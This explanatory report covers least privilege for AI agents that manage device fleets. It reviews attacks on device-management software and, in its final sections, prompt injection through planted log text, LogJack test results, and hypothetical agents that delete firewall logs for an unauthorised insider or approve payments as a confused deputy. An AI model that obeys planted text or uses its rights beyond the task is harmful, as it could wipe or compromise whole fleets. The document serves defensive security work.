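# Least privilege for AI agents that administer enterprise device fleets

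## What is fleet-wide control, and where do AI agents hold it?

Device management software lets an organisation control its laptops, phones and servers from one place. An administrator at a web console can install a program, change a security setting, run a script or erase a disk on a machine in another country, and can send the same command to thousands of machines at once. A fleet is all the devices that one organisation or service provider manages through one system. Vendors now connect this software to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools. These agents rank missing security updates, write scripts, answer employees' requests for help and cut infected computers off from the network.

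The principle of least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, is that a program or person should hold only the rights its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The principle is hard to apply to an agent that administers a fleet, partly because of how agents work and partly because management software is designed to concentrate a great deal of power.

### The path of one command

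Microsoft's *Use PowerShell Scripts on Windows Devices in Intune* describes a short procedure for running a script on a company's Windows laptops through Intune, a cloud service for managing devices. The administrator signs in to the console, uploads a script of less than 200 KB written in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, and chooses which account it will run under. By default, the script has only the rights of whoever is logged on to the laptop. The other setting runs it as SYSTEM, the built-in Windows account that has almost complete control of the machine (its counterpart on macOS and Linux is root). The administrator then picks one or more groups of users or devices and clicks Add. Intune deploys the script to every device in those groups, unless the organisation has switched on a rule that requires a second administrator's approval.

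Each laptop has an endpoint client, a program that carries out commands from the management server, here Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft notes that Intune's endpoint client installs automatically when an administrator assigns a script or a desktop application to the device or its user. The client contacts the server, fetches the new script, runs it and reports the result, even if nobody is signed in to the laptop. If the script fails, the client tries again at each of the next three check-ins.

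Stopping a command can take longer than sending it. When a company stops managing a laptop, Intune's endpoint client detects the change only at its next check-in, usually within eight hours, and scripts already stored on the machine can run in the meantime. Other management products have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In Atera, for example, a command keeps running on the device after the technician closes the window that sent it, according to the company's *Scripts FAQ*.

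A single console can change every device because of two features of this design. First, the endpoint client permanently holds the highest rights on its machine, which it needs to install software and change security settings, and it runs what the server sends. Nothing on the laptop checks whether a command is sensible. Second, the administrator sends commands to groups, so a command to fifty thousand laptops takes no more effort than a command to five. Commands therefore have to be restricted before the server sends them, through rules about who can sign in to the console, which commands the server accepts from them and which groups they may target.

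A managed service provider (MSP) runs IT for many client organisations, so one of its consoles can reach all of their device fleets. In its *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA cited an estimate that about 90% of small and medium-sized American businesses rely on MSPs. It warned that an attacker who gained access to the providers' management software could get into thousands of customer networks.

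### Four kinds of tool

MSPs mostly use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software. CISA defines RMM as software on a device that continuously monitors the device's health and allows unattended administration, including changes to security settings, installed applications and local accounts. Unified endpoint management (UEM) software, such as Intune, is for organisations that manage their own devices. It covers phones as well as computers, and operators use it to set policies, distribute applications, run scripts and wipe lost or stolen devices.

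Patch management is narrower. It finds missing updates and installs approved ones on a schedule, often on a small pilot group first. The operator chooses among updates and does not normally write commands, although the updates install with high privileges. In practice the categories overlap. *Autonomous endpoint management* (Kreisa, 2026) points out that many current RMM products also automate patching, scripting and repairs, so a product's name does not reliably indicate what a stolen login or a mistaken agent could do with it.

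Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software acts on security alerts, for example by cutting a laptop off from the network. It does not need its own endpoint client, because it can send commands through other products' programming interfaces. Cisco supplies a ready-made step for its security automation that wipes a device managed by Intune. The connector in Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Endpoint Manager (Intune)* requires six Intune permissions, including one for privileged operations on devices and one for changing Intune's administrative roles. A SOAR system's reach is therefore the sum of the permissions other systems have granted it, and cannot be determined by examining the SOAR product alone.

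Autonomous endpoint management is a newer label for software that can start work itself. SuperOps, which sells such software, says that RMM runs scripted and scheduled tasks and UEM waits for a person to trigger an action, while autonomous endpoint management detects a problem, decides on a fix and applies it within rules the IT team has set. It has the same power over the device as the earlier tools. According to SuperOps, the research firm Gartner scored autonomous endpoint management as a separate use case in January 2026 and forecasts that 70% of enterprises will have AI agents running their IT infrastructure by 2029, up from fewer than 5% in 2025.

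### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer scientists set out least privilege in 1975 as one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They argued that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, since fewer programs could have caused it.

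A developer can decide a conventional program's privileges once, because the program does a fixed set of things and a reviewer can read its code to see which rights they require. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method fails for agents because they act on requests in ordinary language, and the right privileges are known only when someone makes the request. In the paper's example, an agent told to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but needs nothing else in the project or in the user's browser session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the correct privileges change. Wiping the agent's working memory and starting again would be safe but would discard useful context. Carrying on means deciding on new rights while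 the agent's memory already contains text from outsiders.

Fleet administration follows the same pattern, with higher stakes. Finding out why one laptop is slow requires reading its status, and fixing it may require running one command on that machine. An agent that handles both requests through a connection that can run scripts on the whole fleet has far more access than either request needs.

A second old idea, the confused deputy, describes how excess rights turn into harm. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its high privileges gets it to use them. *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 paper, introduced the name with a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the billing records. Users could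 name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

According to Hardy, the compiler failed because it worked with both its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. The code was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. He proposed using a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so that a user could pass the compiler a destination only by handing over their own right to write to it. A help-desk agent is in the compiler's position when it holds rights over a whole fleet and acts on a request from an employee who has none.

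### On whose authority a call is made

Management systems offer a partial answer to Hardy's problem, because they can record on whose behalf a program acts. Programs control Intune through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's business cloud, and Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of access to it. In delegated access, the program acts for a signed-in person, and both need authorisation. A program with the delegated permission to read all files can read only the files that this person could open. In application-only access, nobody is signed in, and the program uses an application identity, an account of its own that Microsoft calls a service principal. The permission for reading files has the same name in both cases, but under an application identity the program can read every file in the organisation.

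Microsoft also accepts the command to wipe an Intune device under either delegated or application-only access. With delegated access, the program can wipe only devices that the signed-in administrator's role covers, so a technician who manages one office's laptops cannot use it to wipe devices elsewhere. With application-only access, a program that has the relevant permission can wipe devices without a signed-in user, so no person's role limits which ones. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* describes this as "fully unconstrained access" to everything the permission governs, though some services allow finer limits. Exchange, for example, can restrict a program to particular mailboxes.

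Microsoft recommends application-only access only where a program must run without user input or must reach resources that belong to many people. An agent that patches a fleet overnight meets both conditions. An administrator has to configure these permissions in advance, and the program cannot request them one at a time as it works. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the rights an agent needs depend on the task it receives. An agent under an application identity therefore tends to hold the rights for every task it might get. Security engineers use the term "standing privilege" for a right that is held whether or not the current task needs it.

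Delegated access avoids the worst of this, but it only limits an agent to what the signed-in user can do. If that user is an administrator who controls the entire fleet, the agent can have the same control.

### Recommending, preparing and executing

Products differ in how much of a change they leave to a person. An agent that recommends gives advice, and a person makes the change. An agent that prepares assembles the change, such as a finished script or policy, and a person releases it. An agent that executes makes the change under rules people set beforehand, without anyone approving that particular action. The table places products of 2026 on this scale according to their makers' documentation. Its sources are Microsoft's documentation for four agents in Intune, Atera's for two assistants in an RMM product, and Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* for a SOAR product.

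| Agent | Degree | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Change Review Agent (Microsoft) | Recommends | Assesses requests that await approval and advises what to do with them |
| Vulnerability Remediation Agent (Microsoft) | Recommends | Ranks known weaknesses in the fleet's software by risk |
| Policy Configuration Agent (Microsoft) | Prepares | Turns a document or plain-language request into settings for a new policy |
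| Device Offboarding Agent (Microsoft) | Prepares | Lists stale devices for removal once an administrator approves |
| AI Copilot (Atera) | Prepares | Writes scripts and runs them after a technician confirms |
| Robin (Atera) | Executes | Runs pre-approved scripts and installs approved software for employees |
| Cortex AgentiX agents (Palo Alto Networks) | Prepares or executes | Build and carry out plans made of scripts, commands and set procedures |

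Microsoft's four agents became three on 1 June 2026, when it withdrew the Device Offboarding Agent and sent customers back to Intune's older tools for retiring devices. The Change Review Agent was still in public preview at the end of that month, according to the reseller SoftwareOne (2026), which also describes the whole group as leaving final decisions to the administrator. Microsoft's *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent* likewise describes an agent that provides prioritised suggestions and step-by-step guidance. Microsoft's marketing can be less precise than its manuals. In a demonstration of the Policy Configuration Agent, Microsoft spoke of creating matching policies "automatically", but in the documented procedure the agent proposes values and the administrator then uses it to create the policy.

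Atera's AI Copilot has wider powers than its place in the table suggests. It acts with the rights of the technician using it. According to Atera's *AI Copilot's capabilities*, it can run scripts and device actions on only one machine at a time, and it cannot delete devices or approve requests. But for a technician with administrator rights, it can edit patch policies, create and update roles, and reset a colleague's multi-factor authentication (the second login check). Atera requires confirmation before a reset or a change to a patch policy. A patch policy can govern many machines, so one confirmed change can affect them all despite the one-machine limit on scripts.

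Robin, the other Atera assistant, deals directly with employees by chat or email, with no technician in between. It can execute only a few kinds of action. It can run scripts that the IT team has marked for AI use, install applications the team has approved, and reset a password once the employee has passed a second login check. It can also add people to groups in the company directory or remove them, within the organisation's policies. Group changes need care because membership often determines what a person can open. Atera, the vendor, claims an 80% cut in routine tickets.

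Cortex AgentiX lets customers decide which actions its agents can execute without approval and which they can only prepare. One of its built-in agents handles patching and the containment of infected devices. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security*, sensitive actions never run without the user's explicit approval. But according to *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX*, it is up to customers to mark actions that change production systems as sensitive, so an unmarked action may run without approval. The agents are also limited to the permissions of the person using them, so a user who isn't allowed to isolate a laptop can't have an agent do it.

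This last safeguard works inside the SOAR product. If a platform checks the user's role itself and then calls Intune under an application identity, Intune cannot check that role, so only the platform's own check limits the action to the user's rights.

Vendors describe agents that go further towards executing actions themselves. CrowdStrike advertises a setting for each workflow that ranges from human approval to fully autonomous operation. SuperOps claims that autonomous platforms can handle patching from start to finish without a person approving each stage, acting alone where confidence is high and passing other cases to staff. It also advises customers to begin with reversible actions, and warns that a bad patch pushed autonomously can hit thousands of machines before anyone looks. Other announcements don't make clear whether an agent executes actions or only prepares them. In a press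 release, for example, Tanium, which also sells endpoint management software, credited its Ask Agent with both "autonomous decision-making" and human oversight.

Kreisa reports a 2026 survey in which 73% of system administrators said endpoint management should be mostly or fully automated, but 75% worried about unsupervised AI controlling systems. Kreisa's employer, PDQ, sells endpoint management with approval controls and has a commercial interest in that finding. The uses of AI that the administrators valued most were largely reporting, monitoring and setting priorities, which an agent can often do with read-only access.

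## What have attacks on device-management software shown?

Attackers, like administrators, value device-management software because one command reaches every machine. Between 2020 and 2026, attackers gained this control through a vendor's update, management servers, a supplier's application identity and a customer's own administrator account. The route matters because a limit stops an attacker only if it is enforced by a part of the system that the attacker does not control.

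These incidents matter to an organisation that plans to connect an AI agent to its fleet, because the agent would hold rights like those the attackers took. The victims' own AI agents did not cause any of the incidents, although Microsoft says the attackers used AI agents in one of them.

### A poisoned update from the vendor

By September 2019 intruders had broken into SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors and manages networks and servers. In February 2020 they hid a back door in Orion's code. Customers who installed Orion's updates from March onward also installed the back door, and SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 did so. The US government, which attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, found that the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while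 investigating a breach of its own network.

SolarWinds had signed the update with its genuine certificate, so a device that checked the signature would have accepted it. The hidden code also waited up to two weeks before it contacted the attackers, so a short trial on a few test machines would have turned up nothing. Customers did control how much access they gave Orion. The back door could not contact the attackers from an Orion server that could not connect freely to the internet, and intruders could do less with a server that could only read the status of other systems.

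### Control of the management server

An attacker who takes over a management server does not need passwords for the managed devices, because the client software on them already runs whatever the server sends. In July 2021 the ransomware gang REvil took over servers running VSA, Kaseya's RMM product. Many of the servers belonged to MSPs, and the gang used them to send ransomware to the MSPs' customers. According to The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*, REvil compromised 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and then about 1,500 businesses downstream. The Swedish grocery chain Coop closed hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working.

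A smaller attack in 2025 suggests that independent security software and monitoring can limit the damage after an intruder takes over the management server. Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* describes an intruder who gained access to an MSP's server for SimpleHelp, another RMM product. The intruder collected device names, user names and network details from several of the MSP's clients, and pushed ransomware to their computers. One client had Sophos endpoint protection and a Sophos team watching its network, which together blocked the ransomware and shut the intruder out. The intruder stole and encrypted data from the MSP and the clients without that service. This is a single case reported by the company that sells the service, but the result is plausible because the protection ran on the client's devices and the SimpleHelp server did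 not control it.

This kind of protection can also fail, because the endpoint client usually has enough power to attack it. Huntress' *Threat Advisory* (2026) covers attacks through Bomgar, a remote-support product that BeyondTrust now sells under its own name. Huntress is a security company that monitors smaller businesses for intruders. In an incident on 12 April 2026, it found that attackers had installed drivers meant to shut down security software before running ransomware through a Bomgar session. In other incidents, attackers created new administrator accounts and installed more remote-management products, including AnyDesk and Atera, so removing Bomgar would not have ended their access.

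BeyondTrust had released a fix for a critical flaw in Bomgar on 6 February. Huntress saw a first burst of attacks from 12 February, which hit at least ten organisations, and a second from about 3 April. It could not confirm the cause, but the affected organisations were running outdated versions. On 14 April attackers used a dental software company's Bomgar system to deploy ransomware, which affected three companies downstream. The next day an attack on an MSP put 78 businesses at risk through the MSP's access, and they were isolated as a defensive measure. Huntress saw further exploitation at four of the MSP's customers.

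In August 2026 the same problem affected N-central, an RMM product that thousands of MSPs use. A flaw let attackers without a login take full administrative control of an N-central server, The Record reports. N-able, N-central's maker, first detected an attack on 31 July. On 2 August it issued an emergency fix, and a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Storm-1175 began deploying a new strain. Microsoft considered N-central the likely way in but had not confirmed it. The first fix was not enough, so N-able issued a second on 6 August. It said it had contacted a "limited number" of affected customers, and nobody has published a count of the downstream businesses affected.

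Many N-central servers remained exposed after patches were released. Huntress found that more than half of the cloud servers it could reach among its partners still lacked the patches, as did 28.6% of the servers that partners hosted themselves. It advised some operators to consider switching N-central off, but warned that they would lose central visibility, patching and remote access when they might need them most. Switching off the server would also leave an AI agent that depends on it unable to repair anything.

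In 2024, attackers used ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote-access product, as a route to deploy ransomware on downstream systems. Huntress' *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays* reports that in 2026 attackers used the product's cloud-hosted consoles to install unauthorised copies of its client on hundreds of managed endpoints. Lojo (2026), in *Huntress Warns of ScreenConnect Attacks Across MSPs*, reported 288 affected endpoints on 12 November. Huntress' *Rogue ScreenConnect Installations Across Unrelated Hosts Suggest Worm-Like Activity* examines related activity in which modified clients automatically passed scripts to newly connected machines. Once that begins, the attacker no longer has to send each command, and blocking the console does not stop the spread.

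A separate ScreenConnect flaw exposed the technicians by letting someone transfer files without authorisation through an active remote session (Jones, 2026, *Critical flaw in ScreenConnect exploited to run malicious files*). Attackers joined sessions as guests and waited for a technician to connect. They made about 688,000 requests to run a file on 42 MSPs' servers between 20 October and 16 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026), a summary of Huntress' findings. When one technician joined, the attackers had an unauthorised client running on that person's computer in about nine seconds. Huntress also found a second technician's client running an attacker's test file and four more technicians with malicious files.

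In this attack, the managed side of the session endangered the administrator's computer. Updating the ScreenConnect server did not help because the flaw was in the technician's client. An agent that opens remote sessions to repair laptops would face the same risk, so the machine it runs on would need the same protection as an administrator's.

### A supplier's application identity

ConnectWise also sells Cloud Backup, formerly called SkyKick, which backs up a company's email, files and Teams chats. Customers gave it the kind of access that a fleet-management agent often receives, although it does not manage devices. Zorz (2026) explains in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* that an administrator at each client organisation grants the software an application identity with broad rights to read and write the organisation's Microsoft 365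 data.

In October 2026 attackers obtained a credential for this identity. The credential worked in every organisation that had approved the application, across the clients of many MSPs. ConnectWise kept it in its own Microsoft environment, so no customer could have leaked it (IntelFusions, *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants*, 2026). A second login check offered no protection, because an application signs in without one.

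Published victim counts differ because some cover attempted break-ins and others cover confirmed or apparent successes. Microsoft reported that the attackers tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments, but it did not disclose how many they entered. Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 organisations by 16 October. According to Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, Huntress later reported attempts at more than 1,000 organisations, of which more than 300 appeared to succeed. A Huntress analyst cautioned that some of those organisations did not have the application, so an apparent success did not always give the attackers access.

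Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) states that the group used AI agents to speed up the attack. ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, or breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. It coordinates a team of agents that can use any language model and need little human direction. Its developer had published it as open source earlier in the year, and announced on 8 October that public releases would end because criminals were misusing it.

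Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's finding that in some environments the agents not only signed in but also explored the directory, added credentials to applications, and made changes involving identities, groups and privileged roles. These actions are unrelated to copying email. The added credentials can keep working as a back door after ConnectWise has secured the original one. Changes to privileged roles can also open a path from a backup service to the device fleet, because the same directory holds the administrator roles that control Intune.

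In several cases across the wider campaign, the attackers went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Microsoft, although most attempts failed (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). A more widely repeated figure, 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, probably describes an earlier, unsuccessful campaign in which the group guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft applied the figure to the ConnectWise attack, but Kapko also reports it as the peak rate of the earlier campaign, and Huntress recorded a much slower pace for the ConnectWise sign-ins. The attackers used the credential on 15 October between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC and moved to a new customer every few seconds. If they tried all 2,250 environments in those 141 minutes, they averaged about 16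 a minute.

Huntress' data support part of Microsoft's account. The sign-ins followed a fixed order, which Huntress attributed to an automated script working through a list of targets. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* calls its data consistent with an AI-driven attack and describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". An ordinary script could produce the same sequence of sign-ins as a language model, so these records show only that the sign-ins were automated. The evidence for AI agents comes from Microsoft, which matched internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations of Storm-0940.

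Investigators also had trouble telling the attack from normal operation. According to Zorz, Huntress saw other ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 organisations. The software signature on those events matched ConnectWise's own, which suggested routine automation, though ConnectWise had not confirmed this. In one further organisation, the activity was clearly hostile. If a supplier's software regularly raises its own privileges, an intruder who does the same is hard to notice.

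ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup and two related services on 17 October, which cut off thousands of managed service providers. It began restoring the services in phases on 21 October. The company was still working with customers to find out whether the attackers had read or taken any data.

### The administrator account at Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers used Intune's wipe command to erase a large number of computers and phones at Stryker, an American medical equipment maker with more than 53,000 employees.

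Much of the public account of the wipe comes from an anonymous source cited by the news site BleepingComputer. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) summarises that account. The attackers compromised an administrator account and created a new account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft's business cloud. They then wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, an average of more than 400 a minute.

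A group called Handala claimed responsibility and said it had hit more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems. It also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. Handala presents itself as pro-Palestinian, but many researchers consider it a front for Iranian state hackers. Its total is not directly comparable with the 80,000 because it includes servers, and Intune mainly manages employees' computers and phones. The group also had a reason to exaggerate the attack's size. The lower figure is more credible, although it depends on one anonymous source.

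Stryker confirmed less, and its account changed during the investigation. In a regulatory filing, Stryker (2026) reported "a global disruption to the Company's Microsoft environment". On 15 March it said that the event was contained to that environment and that its medical products remained safe to use. It had also said that it saw no sign of ransomware or malware. But a filing of 23 March, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, described disruption to the corporate network "including but not limited to the Microsoft environment". Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) for the same day said that the company had believed early in its investigation that no malware was involved. The attack is commonly described as malware-free, but that description relies on a statement that Stryker later qualified. Limits inside Intune would have restricted the wipe, but not necessarily everything else the attackers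 did.

The damage spread well beyond the erased devices. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a filing of 12 March reported continuing disruption to order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Electronic ordering was down, so hospitals had to order through sales representatives. Cyber Daily's *Surgeries delayed as a result of Stryker cyber attack* (2026) reported on 19 March that some surgeries had been delayed. In Britain, the National Health Service warned hospitals about supplies, and an interim ordering system was in place. NHS England's *Stryker Medical* reported no known threat to the health service's systems. Stryker's *A Message To Our Customers* (2026) reported no evidence that the attackers had accessed the systems of its customers, suppliers or partners.

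On 23 March Stryker told investors it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to have a material impact on the company. By 10 April it had fully restored operations and expected no material impact on its 2026 forecast, according to *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that Stryker acknowledged in a filing that the attack had a material impact on its first-quarter earnings. The two statements are consistent if Stryker expected to make up delayed sales later in the year.

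A week after the attack, on 18 March, CISA (2026) issued an alert with three recommendations for Intune and similar products:

- Give each administrative role only the actions it needs for daily work, and only over the users and devices it needs.
- Require login checks that resist phishing, and control privileged accounts more tightly.
- Require approval from a second administrator account for high-impact changes such as wiping devices, running scripts or altering roles. In Intune this feature is called Multi Admin Approval.

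The first recommendation, narrow Intune roles, does not restrict a Global Administrator, so it would have helped most if the compromised account had been unable to create one. The benefit of the second depends on how the attackers took over the account, which the alert does not explain. The third addresses the wipe directly by requiring a second account, but attackers who can create administrators may be able to supply both accounts. None of the three limits how many devices an authorised administrator can wipe in an hour.

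In May, Microsoft (2026) described an attack similar to the one on Stryker, in which another group, Storm-2949, used a compromised identity to take over both cloud systems and endpoints. Microsoft warned that attackers increasingly target identities and central controls rather than individual devices. This access lets them use legitimate administrative features, which often leave fewer signs of an intrusion than malware does.

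### The same rights in an agent's hands

If Stryker had given an agent an account that could wipe every device, Intune would have accepted the agent's wipe commands just as it accepted the attackers'. Anyone who stole the agent's credential, or manipulated the agent into using it, could have caused the same damage. The agent could also have caused it by mistake. An error can disable many computers without any attacker, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

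The Cloud Backup attack is the closest parallel for agents that a vendor runs for many customers. Such an agent typically needs an application identity in each customer's environment, so a theft at the vendor can expose all of them at once. According to Microsoft, the attackers' agents took an identity meant for backup and used it to change credentials and privileged roles. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent will use only the rights its task requires.

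Narrowing an agent's account limits what a thief can do with that account, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the management server and can send commands without the agent. The operator also has to protect the server, including from the agent, whose connection is another way to reach it.

These incidents show how severe the damage could be if an agent made a serious mistake or was manipulated, and how quickly it could happen. At Stryker, the reported wipe lasted three hours, so a person who checked the log the next morning would have found the devices already erased. The incidents don't indicate how often an agent would make such a mistake or be manipulated.

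### Which limits would have reduced the harm?

The table gives answers on whether each of four possible limits would have helped in each incident. The answers are inferences from how the attacks worked, since nobody has repeated the attacks with the limits in place. "Outside the server" means that the limit would have helped only if a system other than the management server had enforced it.

| Incident | Narrower rights | Second approver | Cap on devices per hour | Check on the device itself |
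|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Partly, after the back door was in place | No, the update looked genuine | Partly, by slowing installation | No, the signature was genuine |
| Kaseya VSA, 2021 | No | Outside the server | Outside the server | Yes, if independent of the server |
| SimpleHelp, 2025 | No | Outside the server | Outside the server | Yes, it protected one client |
| Bomgar, 2026 | Partly, at the MSP whose account had high privileges | Outside the server | Outside the server | Partly, attackers tried to disable it |
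| N-central, 2026 | No | Outside the server | Outside the server | Yes, if independent of the server |
| ScreenConnect consoles, 2026 | Partly, if attackers used a technician's login | Yes, if the console enforced it | Partly, but modified clients could spread by themselves | Yes, if it blocked unauthorised clients |
| ScreenConnect technicians, 2026 | Partly, on the technician's computer | No | No | Yes, on the technician's computer |
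| Cloud Backup, 2026 | Partly, against changes to roles and credentials | Partly, for the same changes | No, but a cap on customers per hour would help | No, the attack did not go through a device |
| Stryker, 2026 | Yes, if the account could not create administrators | Yes, if the attackers could not create the approver | Yes | No, the wipe command was genuine |

The cap has the clearest effect in the Stryker case. With a limit of 100 wipes an hour, the attackers could have erased about 300 devices in three hours instead of nearly 80,000, if the account they held could not raise the limit. A company that normally wipes only lost or retired devices would seldom reach such a limit, but it would need an exception for an emergency or a large replacement of old laptops.

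The same cap would do little against someone who controls the management server if that server counts the commands. An intruder with full control can also switch off or bypass approval rules. In the Kaseya and N-central attacks, the remaining defence was on the devices. A security product could block the ransomware, or the endpoint client could reject commands that lack a signature from a second party whose key is not on the server.

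No limit in the table would have kept the SolarWinds back door out altogether. A customer could have slowed the installation, but the update had a valid signature and an approver would have had no reason to reject it. In the Cloud Backup attack, a cap on customers per hour could have reduced the number of organisations affected, but none of the limits would have protected email at the organisations the attackers entered. A backup service has to read everything it copies, so an attacker who controls the service can read the email even if the service has only the rights it needs.

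## How can an agent misuse rights it legitimately holds?

In most of these incidents, the attackers first had to steal a credential or break into a server. An agent that already administers a fleet can do similar damage with its own valid login. An employee without authority may ask it for something harmful, or an outsider may plant instructions in the data it reads. The agent may also choose on its own to use a more powerful tool than the job needs.

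### Requests from people without authority

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to the file systems of company devices so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch on all endpoints and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

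Firewall logs record which network connections a device allowed or blocked, so deleting them can hide an intrusion. In the scenario, the organisation made the deletion possible by giving a patching agent the right to delete files that have nothing to do with patches, and by letting the agent take orders from people who had no authority to give them. Nobody stole a password, and the agent did not misread the request.

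Correcting either mistake would have saved the logs, but neither correction is enough on its own. An agent that could only install approved patches would still have changed every device at the request of someone with no right to order it. An agent that checked who was asking would have refused the insider, but it might still delete the logs if an IT administrator worded a request carelessly.

The guidance gives another hypothetical example of a "confused deputy", an agent that handles purchasing. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and sends carefully worded requests, which lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log attributes these actions to a trusted agent, which delays detection. A fleet agent that uses an application identity could cause the same problem, because the management server would record the agent's account rather than the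 employee who made the request.

Permissions can also go out of date. According to the guidance, if a system checks them once at start-up and reuses the result, an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer holds. For example, a help-desk agent might keep accepting reset requests from a manager who left the department last week.

The agencies' general advice is stricter than what some vendors sell. The agencies say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Ranking missing patches might qualify, but running scripts as SYSTEM on thousands of laptops hardly does. Yet the same document recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, with human approval for high-stakes actions, which would make little sense if agents could never do anything risky. Organisations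 that follow this advice have to decide for themselves which fleet tasks count as low-risk.

### Instructions planted in data

Checking who sent a request does not prevent prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the data it looks up as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

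Much of the data in fleet management comes from people whom the agent should not obey. Employees write the help-desk tickets. Whoever controls a laptop can often change its name, and can influence the log entries and script output that its endpoint client sends back. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions, treats any log that a language model reads as untrusted input for a similar reason. The sender of a request chooses the file names in it and the text that identifies the sender's browser, and an accurate cloud log records these word for word.

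*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested what an outsider could achieve by planting text in the logs an AI agent reads. AIOps is the industry's name for using AI in IT operations. The agents in the study diagnose and repair faults using telemetry, meaning logs, performance figures and records of how requests travel through a system. The simulated attacker had no login and no inside knowledge. An automated tool sent faulty requests to an application's public pages, and the resulting error messages carried the attacker's text into the logs. The burst of errors also set off an alert, which started the agent.

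The planted text gave a believable but false explanation for the errors and recommended one of three harmful repairs: adding a source of malicious software, returning to a version with a known security hole, or weakening a security setting. The researchers tested each repair with three test applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

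Pasquini and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the more capable GPT-4.1. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. These rates therefore measure how often the attack misled the agent, which matters most where an agent can execute its own proposals. Another model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

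In a smaller comparison with GPT-4o, ten standard prompt injections, which openly try to replace the model's task, all failed. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. The false diagnosis probably succeeded where these failed because it looked like an answer to the question the agent was already working on. Agents also made it more convincing by adding true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. A technician reviewing such a proposal would see accurate facts about the company's own system, so human review may not catch the false diagnosis.

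Later tests found large differences between models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in realistic cloud logs and gave the logs to agents built on eight models. The agents could request any command, but the test system intercepted each one before it took effect. When the agents' instructions allowed them to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B requested the planted command word for word in 86.2% of 160 trials, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not fix anything, Llama still requested planted commands in 30% of trials, but no other model did so in more than 2%.

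An agent that scored zero in this test could still be dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised an injection in 115 of the 160 trials, yet in 31 it requested some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Llama also requested dangerous commands in 44% of trials with logs that contained no attack. Some of these logs described incidents that staff had already resolved, to test whether an agent would repeat the old repair. A company's ticket history is full of old repairs, so an agent with this weakness could cause damage without an attacker.

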